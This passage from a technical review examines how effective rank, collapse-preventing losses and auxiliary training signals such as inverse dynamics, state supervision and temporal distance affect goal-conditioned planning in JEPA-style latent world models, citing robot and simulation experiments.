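If only the effective rank of an embedding increases, the effect on success depends on why agents miss their goals. If they miss because the embedding has lost directions, success should rise with rank until the embedding has every goal-relevant direction. If content matters more, the effect depends on what the new directions encode, and twenty extra directions that encode wallpaper should not improve planning. If the problem is how directions are weighted, success should rise until the embedding has the directions a goal needs and then fall, because every further direction adds something irrelevant to the latent cost.

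No experiment changes rank alone, because researchers change a loss or an input, which also alters scale and content. Several studies from 2026 still come close enough to test these predictions.

### The 16-cell grid on DROID

The main test is a grid of 16 world models that *H-JEPA* trained on the DROID robot videos, whose scenes change from episode to episode. The grid has one model for each combination of three settings. The SIGReg weight is 0 or 0.08, the weight of the inverse-dynamics loss is 0, 50, 100 or 200, and target detachment (a stop-gradient on the embedding to be predicted) is on or off.

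| SIGReg | Inverse dynamics | Models | Effective rank (out of 384) | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | any weight | 8 | 1 to 14 | worse than not moving |
| on | off | 2 | high | close to not moving |
| on | 50, 100 or 200 | 6 | high | good, best at 100 |

Detachment made no difference to these outcomes. Without SIGReg, the embedding collapsed in both the detached and non-detached versions. With both losses active, the two versions differed by less than the spread between planner seeds.

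The two models that use SIGReg alone count against the prediction that success rises with rank, because their rank is high but their plans are nearly useless. This would be expected if the embedding's directions mostly encode the background, which *H-JEPA*'s feasibility proof shows SIGReg permits.

The eight models without SIGReg do not prove that a high rank is necessary, because the number of directions does not explain why they failed. A DROID action has seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one for its opening. An embedding with 14 directions has room for all of these. Six of the eight models also had an inverse dynamics term in their loss, which pushed them to encode the arm's motion. The models may have encoded the arm's position at so small a scale that prediction errors obscured it, but *H-JEPA* gives no readouts for them that would confirm this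 or rule it out. Their low rank shows that training went wrong, but it does not show which loss of information ruined the plans.

### What the path score measures

To compare a plan's gripper path with the expert's, *H-JEPA* uses the Fréchet distance d_F. Imagine two people walking along the two paths, each at any speed but never backwards, and joined by a leash. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both finish. With p for the planned path, p̃ for the expert's and 0 for staying still,

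fidelity = [ d_F(0, p̃) − d_F(p, p̃) ] / d_F(0, p̃).

The score compares a plan's distance from the expert's path with the distance for staying still. If the expert's gripper gets at most 0.40 m from its starting point, the distance for staying still is 0.40 m. A plan that strays up to 0.28 m from the expert's path then scores 30%, and one that strays up to 0.72 m scores −80%. *H-JEPA* reports 30.7% for a model with inverse dynamics in its other DROID test, so the model's plan still strays about 70% as far from the expert's path as staying still would.

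The score covers the whole path because the test clips show pick-and-place tasks and are centred on the moment of the grasp. A plan that moved straight to the drop-off point would end in the right place without fetching the object. But the score uses only the gripper's position, so a plan that followed the expert's path with the gripper open would score 100%. A different route that works equally well would also get a lower score.

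*H-JEPA* checked the fidelity score in two simulated environments where the true outcome is known. On Cube, no attempt succeeded below a certain fidelity, but most attempts above it failed too. When the task was to close a kitchen drawer, fidelity had a moderate positive correlation with how far the drawer closed. A large gap in fidelity is therefore fair evidence that one planner is better than another, but poor evidence of how often either would finish the task.

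The grid has other limits. Each cell has one training seed, and the error bars show only the variation from repeated planning with the same model. The researchers stopped five of the collapsed runs early. They scored the plans on just 16 clips, which they had picked for good lighting and visible objects, and no robot carried out any of the plans. However, a separate grid with three training seeds per cell supports the main pattern. Models trained with a large inverse-dynamics weight and a small SIGReg weight barely beat not moving, and those trained with a large SIGReg weight and a small inverse-dynamics weight did worse.

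### Retrieval survives when distances shrink

*JEPA Policy* removed the action loss as a control, on one task with one seed. The embedding collapsed, but the model still did well on a retrieval test in which it had to pick the embedding of the camera image 0.2 seconds later from 256 candidates.

| Measure | With the action loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (out of 384) | 181 | 24 |
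| Variance outside the 32 strongest directions | 17% | 0.14% |
| Cosine similarity of two different samples | 0.021 | 0.918 |
| Correct future ranked first among 256 | 52.5% | 97.6% |

Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2(1 − c)) apart, so the typical distance between two samples' embeddings is 1.40 with the action loss and 0.40 without it. Without the action loss, 92% of the embedding's energy (its summed squared length) lies in the shared mean, so most of each vector is the same for every sample.

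Retrieval can still work when the distances between embeddings shrink, because it depends only on which candidate is nearest. If a prediction is 0.05 from the right embedding and 0.40 from a typical wrong one, the right one is eight times closer. If every distance were ten times smaller, that ratio would be the same.

A fixed success threshold has no such protection. Suppose a designer counts a goal as reached when the latent distance to it is below 0.5, which is reasonable for an embedding whose unrelated samples are 1.40 apart. After the collapse, unrelated samples are 0.40 apart, so a typical pair of observations meets the threshold. The agent could then be rewarded for most of its goals without moving. *JEPA Policy* uses no goal images and sets no such threshold, so this result is calculated from its figures rather than observed.

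Scaling the threshold down to match the new distances would remove these false successes, but it would not help with goals that differ only along a direction the embedding has lost. Retrieval is a weak test for those goals because a wrong candidate usually differs from the right one in many ways, such as the pose of the arm and the position of the object. It would reveal a missing direction only if the wrong candidates matched the right one in everything except one feature, such as the angle of a part. The rank and the retrieval figures also seem to describe different vectors. The rank is out of 384, the size of the vector that the policy acts on, while the predicted futures are image vectors with 1,024 coordinates from the same encoder.

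The rest of the audit gives little evidence that higher rank improves success. With the action loss, 32 directions held about 95% of the variance in the encoder's embedding on two tasks, which put it at or past the audit's boundary for low rank. The policy's best checkpoints still succeeded 92.5% and 96.7% of the time on those tasks, among its best results. When the researchers added SIGReg, success fell on all five tasks they tried, including from 77.5% to 12.5% on a coffee-making task and from 92.5% to 0% on one with two moka pots. They tried only one SIGReg weight, so a smaller weight might have lowered success less.

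### Changing rank in a healthy embedding

Among embeddings that have not collapsed and already use dozens of directions, a higher rank has often gone with worse planning. Zhao and colleagues report that the more Sub-JEPA lowered the effective rank relative to LeWorldModel, the more planning success improved. They call this strong support for their view that a full-space Gaussian target forces the rank too high. However, the comparison covers only four environments, which differ in much besides rank. Loosening the penalty too much can also hurt planning, since splitting it over too many subspaces cut success on Push-T to 9% in their own results.

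Jang and Ryoo come closer to changing only the number of directions, because they keep the trained model fixed and vary how many directions the latent cost uses. They found gains in navigation but none on Push-T, which fits the prediction that success peaks at a task-dependent number of directions, provided that the planner keeps the right ones.

### Goal codes with the same identity and different geometry

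What happens if every goal keeps a code of its own but the distances between the codes change? Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this in simulated mazes. They started from the temporal-distance representation of Park and colleagues, which describes a goal by how many steps away it is from other states. In a maze these distances are shortest paths, so a computer can find them exactly. With K landmark states a₁, …, a_K, the code for goal g is

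φ(g) = [ d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g) ],

where d is the shortest-path distance and K is 256 in most of the mazes. Sakib and colleagues then trained the same two offline learners (which learn from a fixed dataset) with the exact code, with Park and colleagues' learned approximation of it, and with deliberately damaged versions.

They graded each code by the rank correlation between its estimate of the distance from state s to goal g and the true distance. The estimate was the length of the shortest route through a landmark, minᵢ [ d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g) ]. One kind of damage left the correlation at 0.997 for nearby goals but lowered it from 1.00 to −0.41 for the most distant quarter. In the largest ant maze, this damage lowered success by 6.4 points for one learner and 5.1 for the other, but neither drop was distinguishable from zero.

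They also replaced the code with random numbers, drawn once for each maze cell, which identify the goal's cell but contain no information about distance. The table shows the success of one of the learners, GCIVL, in the same maze when it received each code as the goal and when it received the same kind of code as an addition to the agent's current state.

| Code | As the goal (%) | Added to the current state (%) |
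|---|---|---|
| Learned distances | 32.2 | – |
| Exact distances | 30.0 | 64.7 |
| Random numbers | 31.9 | 71.5 |

The random goal code probably comes closest to raising rank alone, although Sakib and colleagues do not frame it this way. Shortest-path distances from neighbouring landmarks are almost the same, so the exact codes must vary mainly along a few directions. Independent random numbers spread their variance over nearly all 256 directions. The rank presumably rose a great deal, and each goal cell remained identifiable, but success stayed at about 30%.

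The right-hand column shows that spreading out the state input, rather than the goal input, can help a policy. Sakib and colleagues argue that the network needs to tell the agent's positions apart. Their best method, which adds sine and cosine waves of the agent's coordinates to the input, reached 83.9%. Long waves, which keep neighbouring positions similar, worked better than short ones, so the gain doesn't come from separation alone. The benefit did not carry over to a simpler point maze, where coordinates already make up most of the input.

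Sakib and colleagues conclude that goal representations are saturated in these tasks, but one of their experiments narrows that claim. The network usually takes the joined state and goal vectors as input. Replacing this input with an attention mechanism that uses the state to select among landmark distances raised success from 30.0% to 63.2% with the exact code, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with the learned code. An accurate goal code therefore raised success by 27 points once the network could use it.

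The study also cannot show what happens when goals merge, because every code gives each maze cell its own vector and the reward depends on whether the agent reaches the goal, not on latent distance. The codes ignore the pose of the ant's legs, but this is harmless because the goals are locations.

### Does the latent cost rank plans correctly?

A planner that uses latent distance must rank better outcomes ahead of worse ones, and distinct codes alone don't ensure that it will. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested how well latent costs rank outcomes. For each pair of a starting state and a goal, they drew 64 random action sequences and computed a latent cost and a real cost for each. The real cost is the distance between the goal and the final state after the actions are run in the simulator. They measured agreement as the rank correlation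 between the two costs, averaged over 30 start-goal pairs. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

They trained LeWorldModel with and without SIGReg.

| Task | Success with SIGReg (%) | Success without (%) | Agreement with SIGReg | Agreement without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 49.3 | 2.0 | 0.280 | 0.031 |
| Two-Room | 98.0 | 41.3 | 0.549 | 0.012 |
| Reacher | 82.0 | 10.7 | 0.504 | 0.001 |

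The cause is visible in the costs of the random plans. With SIGReg, the highest cost was between 3 and 30 times the lowest. Without it, the ratio was about 1.005, so the planner had almost no basis for choosing between plans. This is the clearest evidence that preventing collapse is necessary for planning by latent distance. Unlike the DROID grid, it comes from plans that an agent carried out, though only in simulation.

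Models that avoided collapse still differed widely in how well they planned. On Push-T, Wang and colleagues compared four models that all used SIGReg to prevent collapse but differed in their additional losses. Success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%, even though linear readouts of the state and the actions were almost equally accurate for all four, with R² differing by at most 0.03. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised agreement from 0.280 to 0.420 and success to 64.0%. Adding a further loss, for predicting the demonstrated action from the current and goal embeddings, raised success to 92.7% but left agreement almost unchanged at 0.412.

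The gap between 49.3% and 92.7% may partly reflect differences in how fast the models learn. Maes and colleagues reached 96% on Push-T with LeWorldModel alone, so the baseline here was probably far from fully trained. The three seeds behind each result vary the evaluation, so the reported spread doesn't include variation from retraining the models.

Wang and colleagues also derive a condition under which the latent cost must rank two plans correctly. Suppose the encoder stretches every relevant difference between states by a factor of at least μ and at most L, and the predicted final embedding is off by at most ε. If plan i has a real cost of cᵢ and plan j has a higher one, cⱼ, the latent cost is certain to prefer plan i when

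μcⱼ > Lcᵢ + 2ε.

In the gripper-and-drawer example, L is 1 and μ is 0.05, so even with perfect prediction, the guarantee holds only if one plan is more than 20 times worse than the other. A high effective rank doesn't ensure that μ is close to L, because a single weak direction among a hundred hardly changes the rank but determines μ. Wang and colleagues point out that SIGReg doesn't guarantee a lower limit on μ either.

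### Better ranking without more success

Agreement over random plans predicts success imperfectly. In the Push-T comparison, the last loss raised success by 28.7 points without improving agreement. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found a similar mismatch when comparing three objectives. The one that predicted spatial distance best, with a score of 0.99, led to 88% planning success, while one that scored 0.82 led to 98%.

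A planner ends up choosing among fairly good plans with only small differences between them. *D-JEPA* (2026) took the four plans with the lowest predicted cost in each situation and compared those costs with the latent costs of the real outcomes. The rank correlation was below 0.13 for both models tested. Both costs use the same encoder, so this failure comes from the predictor, and a higher embedding rank would not obviously fix it.

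A better scorer can't help when none of the candidate plans would succeed, which is sometimes the case. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) trained two alternative scorers for plans. The first has two outputs, which reduced the regret of the top choice (how much worse it is than the best candidate) from 2.636 to 1.332 and 1.717 on a fixed set of candidates. The second scorer also ranked fixed candidates better, but neither scorer raised planning success. In one test of the second scorer, the agent succeeded in 0 of 48 cases both with and without it, because none of the candidates would have succeeded.

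*IMWM* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that the existing latent cost ranks plans well. It replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator's true dynamics, so only the encoder could cause a wrong ranking, and checked 300 candidate plans at each of 1,200 planning steps per environment. On Cube, 77.0% of the steps had at least one plan that reached the goal, and the latent cost ranked such a plan first in 95.6% of those steps. In Two-Room, it did so in 99.6%. *IMWM* concludes that the planner fails mostly because its search doesn't propose a good plan.

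In Cube, Zeng and colleagues found that the encoder embedded a misplaced cube closer to the goal than a correctly placed one. Such errors are uncommon in a fixed scene with goals that specify only the cube's position. *IMWM* reports that the encoder preferred a failing plan in 4.4% of the Cube steps where a successful one was available, or about 40 of 924. Nobody seems to have made the same count for goals that specify a rotation, or for scenes that change.

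### How many directions a goal needs

If goals can vary in d independent ways, a continuous encoder whose embeddings span fewer than d directions must give some different goals the same embedding. Places in a maze need two directions. The position and angle of the block in Push-T need three, or five if the goal also includes the arm's position. Even with more directions than this minimum, different goals can get the same embedding, because the directions may encode something else.

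These minimums are far below the embeddings' 192 or 384 coordinates, so a high effective rank isn't necessary. A low effective rank also doesn't prove that goals have merged, since it may only mean that some directions are weak. Kang and colleagues measured effective ranks of 74 to 111 out of 192 in models trained with SIGReg, far above any of these minimums, so rank is unlikely to limit those models.

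How far a high rank can be trusted depends on the goals. For places and object positions in a fixed scene, an embedding that has not collapsed usually contains the information needed to identify the goal, and the remaining failures come from the weights, the predictor or the search. For rotations and small parts, a high rank is a less reliable sign. Maes and colleagues ran nonlinear readouts on Cube and recovered almost none of the gripper's rotation from LeWorldModel, although SIGReg was active throughout its training. When the scene changes between episodes, a high rank is hardly evidence that the embedding encodes the goal, since the DROID models with SIGReg alone had a high rank and still planned little better than a robot that stays where it is.

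## Which training signals recover the directions a goal needs

An embedding can satisfy a penalty that keeps it spread out by encoding the background, so another training signal has to determine what it encodes. Researchers have tied embeddings to the agent's actions, measurements of the physical state and elapsed time, and have changed which negatives a contrastive learner uses.

All of these signals can be usefully checked against one example. A robot arm is next to two bins, the right-hand bin holds a block, and the user supplies a goal picture of the block in the left-hand bin. The latent cost can guide the arm only if the embedding encodes the block's position even when the arm is far from it.

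### Recovering the action

In *H-JEPA*, the inverse-dynamics loss is

L_idm = (1/(T−1)) Σₜ (1/d_a) ‖I(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²,

where I is the small network that recovers the action from two consecutive embeddings, T is the number of frames in a clip and d_a is the number of coordinates in an action.

An embedding that stays constant within an episode cannot make this loss small. Both inputs to I are then the same vector, which depends only on the background b. The best available guess is the average action for that background, so the loss cannot fall below the average over time of

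(1/d_a) [ Var(aₜ) − Var(E[aₜ | b]) ],

where Var adds up the variances of the coordinates. If each action coordinate has variance 1 and the background says nothing about the actions, this floor is 1. With a weight of 50 on the loss, slow-feature collapse therefore costs 50. The extra loss that pooled SIGReg imposed on the same collapse in the DROID test was about 0.001.

The floor depends on how the actions vary. DROID's gripper command is 10 to 100 times larger than its movement commands, so *H-JEPA* rescales each coordinate to stop the gripper from dominating the loss. At the upper levels of its hierarchy, the network predicts a learned summary of several actions. A constant summary would lower the floor to zero, so *H-JEPA* applies a stop-gradient and a small SIGReg penalty to the summary.

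The floor also applies only to exact collapse. Suppose one coordinate encodes the arm's displacement with gain g, and unrelated variation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. For an action of variance 1, the best readout has an error of

0.0001 / (g² + 0.0001).

Raising the gain g from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.01, and raising it further to 1 lowers the loss by only another 0.01. Inverse dynamics therefore makes the arm's motion recoverable but does little to strengthen its encoding. At g = 0.1, an arm that is one unit out of place adds only 0.1 to the latent distance.

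### The three-dot experiment

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* tests what inverse dynamics leaves out by adding two dots to the moving-dot videos. Each dot has its own colour channel. The actions control the first dot. The second moves in a similar way, but the model never receives its actions. The third stays still throughout each video, but its position differs between videos. A good embedding would encode the controlled dot and the stationary dot and ignore the second dot, whose random movements no model can predict.

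As before, linear probes estimated the positions from the embeddings the predictor computed. The table gives the root-mean-square error over 17 time steps, averaged over three seeds, for positions in a unit square.

| Training | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with VICReg's penalties | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Prediction with SimCLR's loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
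| Prediction with inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| None (random weights) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| None (always guess the centre) | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Networks trained with VICReg's penalties or SimCLR's loss locate the stationary dot but do badly on the controlled one, where VICReg does worse than an untrained network. A network trained on inverse dynamics has an error of only 0.035 on the controlled dot, but its error on the stationary dot is 0.272, no better than the untrained network's 0.265. *H-JEPA* gives 0.235 as the chance level for these results, but that figure is the untrained network's error on the controlled dot.

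SimCLR's embedding may have encoded all three dots in the first frame, while its predictor failed to use the actions. Its error on both moving dots was 0.193, close to the 0.180 that supervised training reached on the random dot. That dot's path is unpredictable, so 0.180 is probably about the error one gets from knowing only where a dot started.

With pixel reconstruction, the encoder captured the positions of both dots that a goal could specify, so it can represent them together. The inverse-dynamics model had no variance or covariance penalty, so the experiment shows what inverse dynamics misses when nothing else encourages the embeddings to spread out.

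### A block the arm is not touching

Unlike the stationary dot, the block has to move to meet the user's goal. Suppose an action a shifts the arm from x to x + a. An embedding of only the arm's position is enough to recover a exactly, so also encoding the block cannot lower the inverse-dynamics loss. Encoding the block doesn't lower the prediction loss either, since it adds no error if the block stays at rest and some error if the block sometimes slips. Training on both losses can therefore produce an embedding that omits the block.

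With such an embedding, the latent cost depends only on the arm. If the goal picture shows the block in the left-hand bin and the arm where it already is, the latent cost starts at zero, and doing nothing minimizes it. If the picture shows the arm above the left-hand bin, the arm moves there without the block.

Contact adds only a little to the benefit of encoding the block. While the arm grips the block, the two move together, so the action can also be predicted from the block's motion. Suppose the action can be predicted from the arm alone with an error of 0.01, and from the gripped block with an independent error of the same size. Averaging the two estimates halves the error to 0.005. If the arm holds the block in 10% of frames, encoding the block lowers the average loss from 0.01 to 0.0095. Encoding the arm lowered the loss from 1 to 0.01, a reduction about 2,000 times as large.

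In a fixed scene, spread penalties can fill this gap. Terver and colleagues' full model, which combines spread penalties with inverse dynamics, succeeds in Two Rooms, where the agent has to know the position of a wall that, like the stationary dot, stays still within each episode. This gives some support for combining the two signals. Presumably the spread penalties kept the wall in the embedding and inverse dynamics kept the agent. If every episode takes place in a different room, however, the spread penalties may fill the embedding's directions with information about the furniture rather than the block. No published test seems to repeat the three-dot experiment with both signals.

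*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to divide the embedding into a controllable and an uncontrollable subspace, and reports better robustness than with the ordinary inverse-dynamics loss. The division reserves room for content that the actions do not reveal, but it alone does not distinguish a block that the arm could pick up later from a picture on the wall. The embedding is more likely to lose an untouched block in *Sensorimotor World Models*, which *CF-JEPA* describes as removing SIGReg from LeWorldModel and using inverse dynamics to prevent collapse. Without SIGReg, there is no spread penalty to keep the block in the embedding.

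### Why the two weights need joint tuning

On DROID, plans were poor when either SIGReg or inverse dynamics had a large weight and the other a small one. *H-JEPA* found a wide range of pairs in between that worked, so a designer who raises one weight should raise the other. It used 0.08 for SIGReg and 100 for inverse dynamics, a pair within one standard error of the best. With these weights, the inverse-dynamics term makes up almost all of the training loss. The second level of the hierarchy was much less sensitive to these weights. With the first level frozen, all nine pairs tested gave similar planning scores.

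The gain calculation suggests why the weights on SIGReg and inverse dynamics both matter. If the SIGReg weight is too low, the embedding can encode the arm at a small scale, because the inverse-dynamics network can amplify it. The latent distance doesn't amplify it, so prediction errors can hide the arm's contribution. If the inverse-dynamics weight is too low, the background can supply most of the spread that SIGReg requires.

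This could also explain why inverse dynamics without any spread penalty recovered the controlled dot well but led to poor plans on DROID. A linear probe can amplify a weakly encoded position, but a planner that compares raw distances cannot. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and neither paper reports the gains needed to confirm or rule out this explanation.

### Supervising the physical state

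A more direct way to keep the block in the embedding is to measure its position and train on the measurement. A simple version of this loss is

‖q(zₜ) − sₜ‖²,

where sₜ is the measured state and q is a small network. It protects the variables in sₜ and gives no protection to anything else. Like inverse dynamics, it makes those variables recoverable without fixing how much they count in the latent distance.

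*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* adds state alignment to inverse dynamics, tying consecutive embeddings to the physical configuration and motion they represent. The model succeeded on 100% of Two-Room tasks, 98% of Push-T tasks and 87% of Cube tasks, and did about as well as LeWorldModel on Reacher. Adding state alignment improved on inverse dynamics alone in all four environments, which suggests that training embeddings only to recover the action leaves out information useful for planning.

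Whether this kind of supervision helps with the block depends on what the designer measures. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) trains single embeddings on the robot's sensor readings, and pairs of embeddings on changes in its joint angles over several time spans. It reports higher planning success than LeWorldModel, and better policies in simulation and on a real robot. Robots usually record their joint angles anyway, so these labels take little extra work to collect. But they describe the robot, whose state inverse dynamics already preserves, and joint angles give no information about a block in a bin the robot has not reached.

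Some variables, such as the speed of a rolling ball, are also invisible in a single image. *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore combines information from several time steps before applying the state supervision. Labels can then protect more variables, but the designer still has to guess in advance which ones users will want to specify.

### Rewarding change between frames

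*H-JEPA* also tries a signal that needs no labels, not even the actions. Slow-feature collapse makes consecutive embeddings identical, so the loss includes

L_sim = (1/(T−1)) Σₜ ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖²

with a negative weight, which rewards change between frames. This term, called time repulsion, depends on pairs of consecutive embeddings, so the proof that SIGReg permits slow-feature collapse does not apply to it.

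To see which content it favours, take a feature with variance 1. Let r be its mean squared change between frames, and let θ be the share of that change that remains unpredictable even when the model knows the action. An arm that follows its commands exactly has θ = 0, and a random walk has θ = 1. Flicker that is new in every frame has r = 2, and the best prediction of it has an error of 1, so θ = 1/2. If the reward has strength w, encoding the feature instead of the background changes the total loss by

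r(θ − w).

The loss favours the feature over the background when θ is less than w. Ideally, w would lie between the arm's θ and the lowest θ of any distractor. If the arm's θ is 0.1, a w of 0.3 would favour the arm and reject the flicker.

DROID had hardly any such range. *H-JEPA* measured θ on a model trained with inverse dynamics and got 0.51, slightly above the 0.5 of pure flicker, so about half the motion in the model's embedding was unpredictable. At w = 0.57, an arm feature with θ = 0.51 and r = 0.5 would lower the loss by 0.03, while flicker would lower it by 0.14, so the reward would favour flicker.

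| Signal | Final planning score (%) | Action sensitivity | Variance within episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg alone | −81.0 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Time repulsion, w = 0.057 | 2.4 | 0.301 | 17 |
| Time repulsion, w = 0.57 | −15.2 | 0.210 | 84 |
| Time repulsion, w = 5.7 | −6.0 | 0.529 | 92 |
| Inverse dynamics | 30.7 | 0.280 | 12 |

All three strengths kept the predictor sensitive to the actions, so time repulsion prevents the predictor from just copying its input. But none of the models planned clearly better than a robot that stays still. The best final score, 2.4%, had a standard error of 5.8 points. The strongest reward gave the highest action sensitivity but led to poor plans. When w exceeds 1, every kind of change lowers the loss, including a random walk.

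A block at rest has r = 0, so time repulsion encourages the model to encode it no more than a static background. There is also evidence for the opposite sign. The Two Rooms model of Terver and colleagues did better with a term that kept consecutive embeddings close together. Inverse dynamics training already preserved the agent's motion in that model, so it could benefit from smoothness without losing information about the agent.

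### Counting the steps between states

Training an embedding to predict temporal distance rewards it for encoding the block even while the block is at rest. If moving the block between bins takes at least 60 steps, a scene with the block on the right is 60 steps from the same scene with the block on the left. An embedding that omits the block gives both scenes the same code, so no function of that embedding can predict 60 steps for this pair and 0 for two identical scenes.

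*Progress-JEPA* (2026), which also appeared as *Temporal-Distance JEPA*, adds a learned temporal cost to LeWorldModel and keeps SIGReg. The method takes training targets from the order of frames within a recording and treats frames from different recordings as far apart. Another term trains the cost to be consistent along predicted sequences of the same length as the planner's. Unlike straight-line distance, the cost can differ between the two directions, so it can represent that a block is quick to knock off a table but slow to put back.

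On Two-Room and Reacher, the paper's planner minimizes the learned cost, and success on Two-Room rose from LeWorldModel's 97.4% to 100.0%. On Push-T and Cube, the planner still uses straight-line distance between embeddings. Success on Cube nevertheless rose by 14.2 points, so the temporal training must have improved the embedding itself. The Cube result is more relevant to lost directions, because the gain on Two-Room could come from reweighting directions the embedding already had. The paper reports no single cost that works best on every task, so the designer has to choose one for each type.

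Whether the embedding keeps the block's position depends on the recordings. If no recording shows a block moving from one bin to the other, no pair of frames within a recording shows how many steps the move takes. Only comparisons between recordings can then separate the two arrangements, and these are guesses because two recordings can pass through the same state. Such comparisons could also bring back slow-feature collapse. If each recording comes from a different room, the wallpaper is enough to tell whether two frames come from the same recording. The tests in the four environments do not check for this.

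### Negatives from the same trajectory

Gulati and Nemenman keep the InfoNCE loss and change only the negatives. For each frame, they use the other frames of the same trajectory as negatives, whereas the usual version uses frames from other trajectories at the same time step.

To see why this makes constant content useless, split each embedding into a part c that stays the same throughout the trajectory and a part mₜ that changes. Suppose the predictor copies c and outputs m̂ₜ for the changing part. If the similarity score is an inner product, the score between the prediction and frame t′ is

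‖c‖² + m̂ₜ·mₜ′.

Every term in the InfoNCE fraction then contains the factor exp(‖c‖²), which cancels and leaves

exp(m̂ₜ·mₜ) / Σₜ′ exp(m̂ₜ·mₜ′).

When negatives come from the same trajectory, an embedding that encodes only the background gives every frame the same score. Its loss is then log T, or 2.8 for a trajectory of 17 frames, the same as under complete collapse. SimCLR also scales embeddings to length 1, so encoding the background is a disadvantage because it leaves less length for the part that changes. With negatives from other trajectories, the background-only embedding could bring the loss close to 0.

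In the moving-dot videos with a fixed noisy background, the new negatives brought the probe's error close to a supervised model's at every noise level tested. They had a similar effect on the pendulum videos, where the embeddings again formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. Longer trajectories also improved the results with the new negatives, but not with the usual ones.

Slowly changing noise can still cause errors. The error was largest when the noise's correlation time was about as long as the trajectory, because the noise then changes enough to distinguish frames but slowly enough to predict. This peak grew with stronger noise and shrank with longer trajectories. The method also needs each trajectory to cover a good part of the possible states. In periodic motion, two frames one full period apart show the same state, but the loss still pushes them apart.

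These tests used probes rather than planning. In related work, Chen, Hou and colleagues improved planning on Cube with random backgrounds using a loss that compares frames within an episode, although they also used SIGReg.

If the block moves during a recording, its position helps to tell frames apart, although the arm's position may already distinguish most of them. If the block stays in one bin for the whole recording, its position is part of c and cancels along with the wallpaper. The wall in Two Rooms and the stationary dot would cancel in the same way. Gulati and Nemenman suggest mixing both kinds of negatives according to what the designer knows about the unwanted content. Adding negatives from other trajectories would reward the encoder for keeping stationary objects, but also for keeping the background.

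### When actions identify the variables behind an image

There is also a theoretical account of when prediction from actions is enough by itself. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, assume that the state consists of d variables and that an image is a smooth, invertible function of the state. The next value of each variable depends on some of the previous variables, on the action and on its own independent noise. Training minimizes

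−E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(zₜ),

where the first term rewards accurate prediction and the entropy H rewards spread.

The main condition is that different actions affect the state variables in sufficiently different ways. With d state variables, the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of each variable's next value, taken with respect to that value, give 2d numbers for each action. There must be 2d + 1 actions for which subtracting the first action's numbers from those of each other action gives an invertible 2d × 2d matrix. If this holds and λ exceeds 1, each coordinate of the best embedding is an invertible function of exactly one state variable. Push-T has five state variables, so the condition requires 11 suitable actions.

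With Gaussian noise, the two derivatives are

−(s − f)/σ² and −1/σ²,

where f is the variable's expected next value and σ is the standard deviation of its noise. If no action changes σ for some variable, the row for its second derivative contains only zeros, so the matrix is not invertible. The theorem therefore requires actions to change how random each variable is, as well as where it is likely to go. An arm whose position is equally noisy under every command fails this condition.

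The block fails the condition more completely. When the arm can't reach the block, no action affects the block's next position or its randomness, so both of its rows are zero. The theorem then gives no guarantee in the case where the user's goal depends on the block. A background that stays constant within an episode fails the condition for the same reason.

The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and in the simulations recovery declines gradually when it fails. Liu and colleagues matched each state variable with one embedding coordinate and averaged the rank correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. The score rose from 0.857 with five distinct actions to 0.959 with fifty, and fell when the actions could change only f or only σ. It also depended sharply on the balance between prediction and a contrastive term that stands in for entropy. The score stayed low when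 prediction had less than half the weight, and peaked at 0.948 when prediction's share was 0.51. The two terms have to be tuned together, as do SIGReg and inverse dynamics.

A high score on this measure is not necessary for reaching goals. On a task from OGBench, a suite of simulated control tasks, a nonlinear readout of PLDM's embedding explained 98.9% of the variance in the state, although the recovery score was only 0.485. The embedding contained the state but mixed its variables across coordinates. If the mixing is a rotation, it leaves every straight-line distance unchanged and does not harm the latent cost. A perfect score also does not guarantee good distances, because each coordinate may stretch its variable unevenly. Separate coordinates would mainly help a designer who wants to weight them, for instance to count the block's position and ignore the arm's.

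Liu and colleagues also trained their model on videos of three types of robot and tested it on two others. Its predicted embeddings explained more than 90% of the variance in the real ones 20 steps ahead. They take this as evidence that the model learned mechanisms that transfer between robots. But an embedding that encoded only the background could score well if the variance is pooled across videos, because the background does not change in 20 steps. The result would be more convincing if they had checked that replacing the actions changes the predictions, as *H-JEPA* does on DROID.
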